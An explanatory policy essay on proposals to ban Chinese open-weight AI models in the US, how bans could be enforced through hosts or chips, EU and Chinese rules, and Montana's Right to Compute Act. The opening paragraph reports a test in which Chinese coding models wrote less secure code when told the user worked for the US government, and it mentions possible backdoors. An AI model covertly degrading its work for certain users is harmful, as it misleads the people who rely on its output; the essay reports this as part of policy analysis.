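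The comparison exaggerates one kind of dependence, because Beijing can't switch off a model that Airbnb runs through an American host, though it could keep the next version from Airbnb. The stronger worry is that a model could behave badly without its users noticing. The Manhattan Institute cites a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which three out of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government. The institute also notes that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees didn't establish that a Chinese model had caused a cyberattack or leak at any of the three companies.

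The committees want Congress and the administration to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommend an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models and components inside a product) and a national initiative to build American open models with public computing power. None of these recommendations is law. They would leave people free to run Alibaba's Qwen at home, and the initiative might give them a better American alternative.

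In November, Hindustan Times carried a Reuters report that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. Disclosure would not directly take away anyone's access, but companies might drop Chinese models to avoid the publicity and then pay more for a replacement.

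Congress has also considered promoting American models. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that every sector benefits from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its case, like the July letter's, is mainly about businesses.

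Garbarino and Moolenaar are Republicans, and Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

### What a ban could reach

A government that wanted to ban an open model could act against its publisher, the companies that host it, the businesses that use it, or the supply of chips for training and running models, and the results would differ a lot depending on which it chose.

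American publishers would have to obey, but Chinese ones might not. American sanctions don't necessarily stop Chinese models from spreading. Z.ai, which the committees call Zhipu, is on a Commerce Department list that restricts what American companies can sell it, but Americans can still download its models.

Rules on open weights are easier to enforce against hosts. MacCarthy points out that most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which have to follow American law. Businesses would probably comply as well, since they are audited and have contracts and reputations to protect. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, though no law required it to.

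Limits on chips work more slowly because they can't affect models that already exist. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and lawmakers were trying to add further limits to the annual defence bill. Such limits could make the next Chinese models weaker, which is what Amodei wants, but people who rely on those models would then have weaker ones too.

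No measure could reliably reach copies that people have already downloaded. A compressed copy of GLM-5.2 fits on an ordinary external drive. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported that some American lawmakers have proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. A developer could build one into a hosted service, but someone with a copy of the weights could run them without it.

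MacCarthy thinks a ban on models that fail safety tests would be worthwhile even if some people evaded it. He compares it with gun control, which he says has improved public safety although criminals can still get guns. But copying a file takes far less work and material than making a gun. Copyright law, another of his examples, is a closer comparison, and it has made piracy less convenient without ending it.

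Suppose 10,000 people use a dangerous open model through hosting companies, and 20 of them are planning attacks. After a ban, 95 percent of the lawful users give up, but only half of the attackers do. The other half buy hardware or find a host abroad. That leaves 499 of the 9,980 lawful users and 10 of the 20 attackers. If each attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack falls from about 18 percent to about 10 percent.

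A ban enforced through hosts might be justified if an attack could start a pandemic, but probably not if the attackers were planning ordinary fraud. The lawful users who kept access would mostly be those who could afford their own hardware, so the ban would hurt ordinary individuals more than rich ones or organised criminals. Small models that run on a laptop would be the hardest to take away.

MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach hosts and customers abroad, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate against the most dangerous models. He thinks the United States would have more influence in talks with China if it required every developer to meet its safety rules before entering the American market.

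Other critics object to broader bans. Just Security, a website on law and national security, published an argument that export controls on American open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would end open access but do little about misuse at home. According to an article for Brookings, an American think tank, banning Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. The article compares such a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices. These arguments are stronger against banning models by country of origin than against banning models that fail a safety test.

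### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act treats open models more leniently than closed ones, up to a limit. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence is exempt from most of the required technical documentation. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

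The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as it would for a closed model. A European who runs the model for private purposes has none of these duties, because they fall on the developer.

Rules based on the number of operations used in training can miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only 58 percent of the EU's limit. Distillation can also give a model abilities that would have taken far more computing power to develop from scratch. The European Commission can classify a model below the limit as a systemic risk, but only after someone notices the danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the rules in several countries, argues that current frameworks aren't equipped for models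 that developers can't recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

China's government has encouraged open releases, but it may restrict them. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. In November, the House committees still said only that Beijing had reportedly considered such limits.

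A Chinese export control on open weights would be hard to enforce if people in China could still download them, because the files would soon reach other countries. Developers would probably have to keep the weights private. People abroad could then lose their main source of strong new models. That would hurt individuals more than an American ban on government use would, and it would also hurt startups and the many countries that can't train such models.

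### Antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, which generally favours markets over regulation, wants American developers to publish strong open-weight models regularly. It thinks people who build on such models choose Chinese ones partly because American releases are too infrequent and unpredictable to plan around.

American AI laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust "safe harbor", a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats, including distillation, without risking penalties for collusion. The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories that use this protection be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

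Individuals would gain a more reliable supply of open models and depend less on the goodwill of a few companies. But the benefit depends on how soon the models are published. If Chinese open models trail the best American ones by four months, an American model published a year after its launch would be about eight months behind its Chinese competitors. Few people would switch to it for its abilities, though some might prefer it for security.

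An earlier release would be more useful but also more dangerous, and it would give rivals a strong model to copy. The Manhattan Institute concedes that few models may be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and acceptable to their developers. Developers could also decide that the antitrust protection isn't a good enough reason to release a model, in which case the public would get nothing.

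The protection could weaken Zuckerberg's balance of power, which depends partly on rival laboratories checking each other. Companies that meet to discuss security could find it easier to agree on prices or delay releases. Congress would have to limit the protection to narrow subjects and let regulators see what the companies discussed.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, adopted in 2025, protects individuals more directly. It treats privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes as a matter of fundamental rights to property and free expression. The state and local governments may restrict this only when doing so is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

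Under this law, a Montana town that tried to stop residents from running open models at home would have to show that the ban served a compelling interest and that a narrower rule wouldn't work. Preventing a biological attack would probably count as a compelling interest. The law also protects companies that own large data centres, and it may help them more than residents because they have more computing power to protect.

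A state law can't override a federal ban, and it doesn't oblige anyone to publish weights or keep hosting them. It also doesn't give computing power to people who have none, as Altman's proposed compute budget would. Montanans have a legal right to run a model on their own laptops, but those who can't afford a good enough laptop still depend on a provider.
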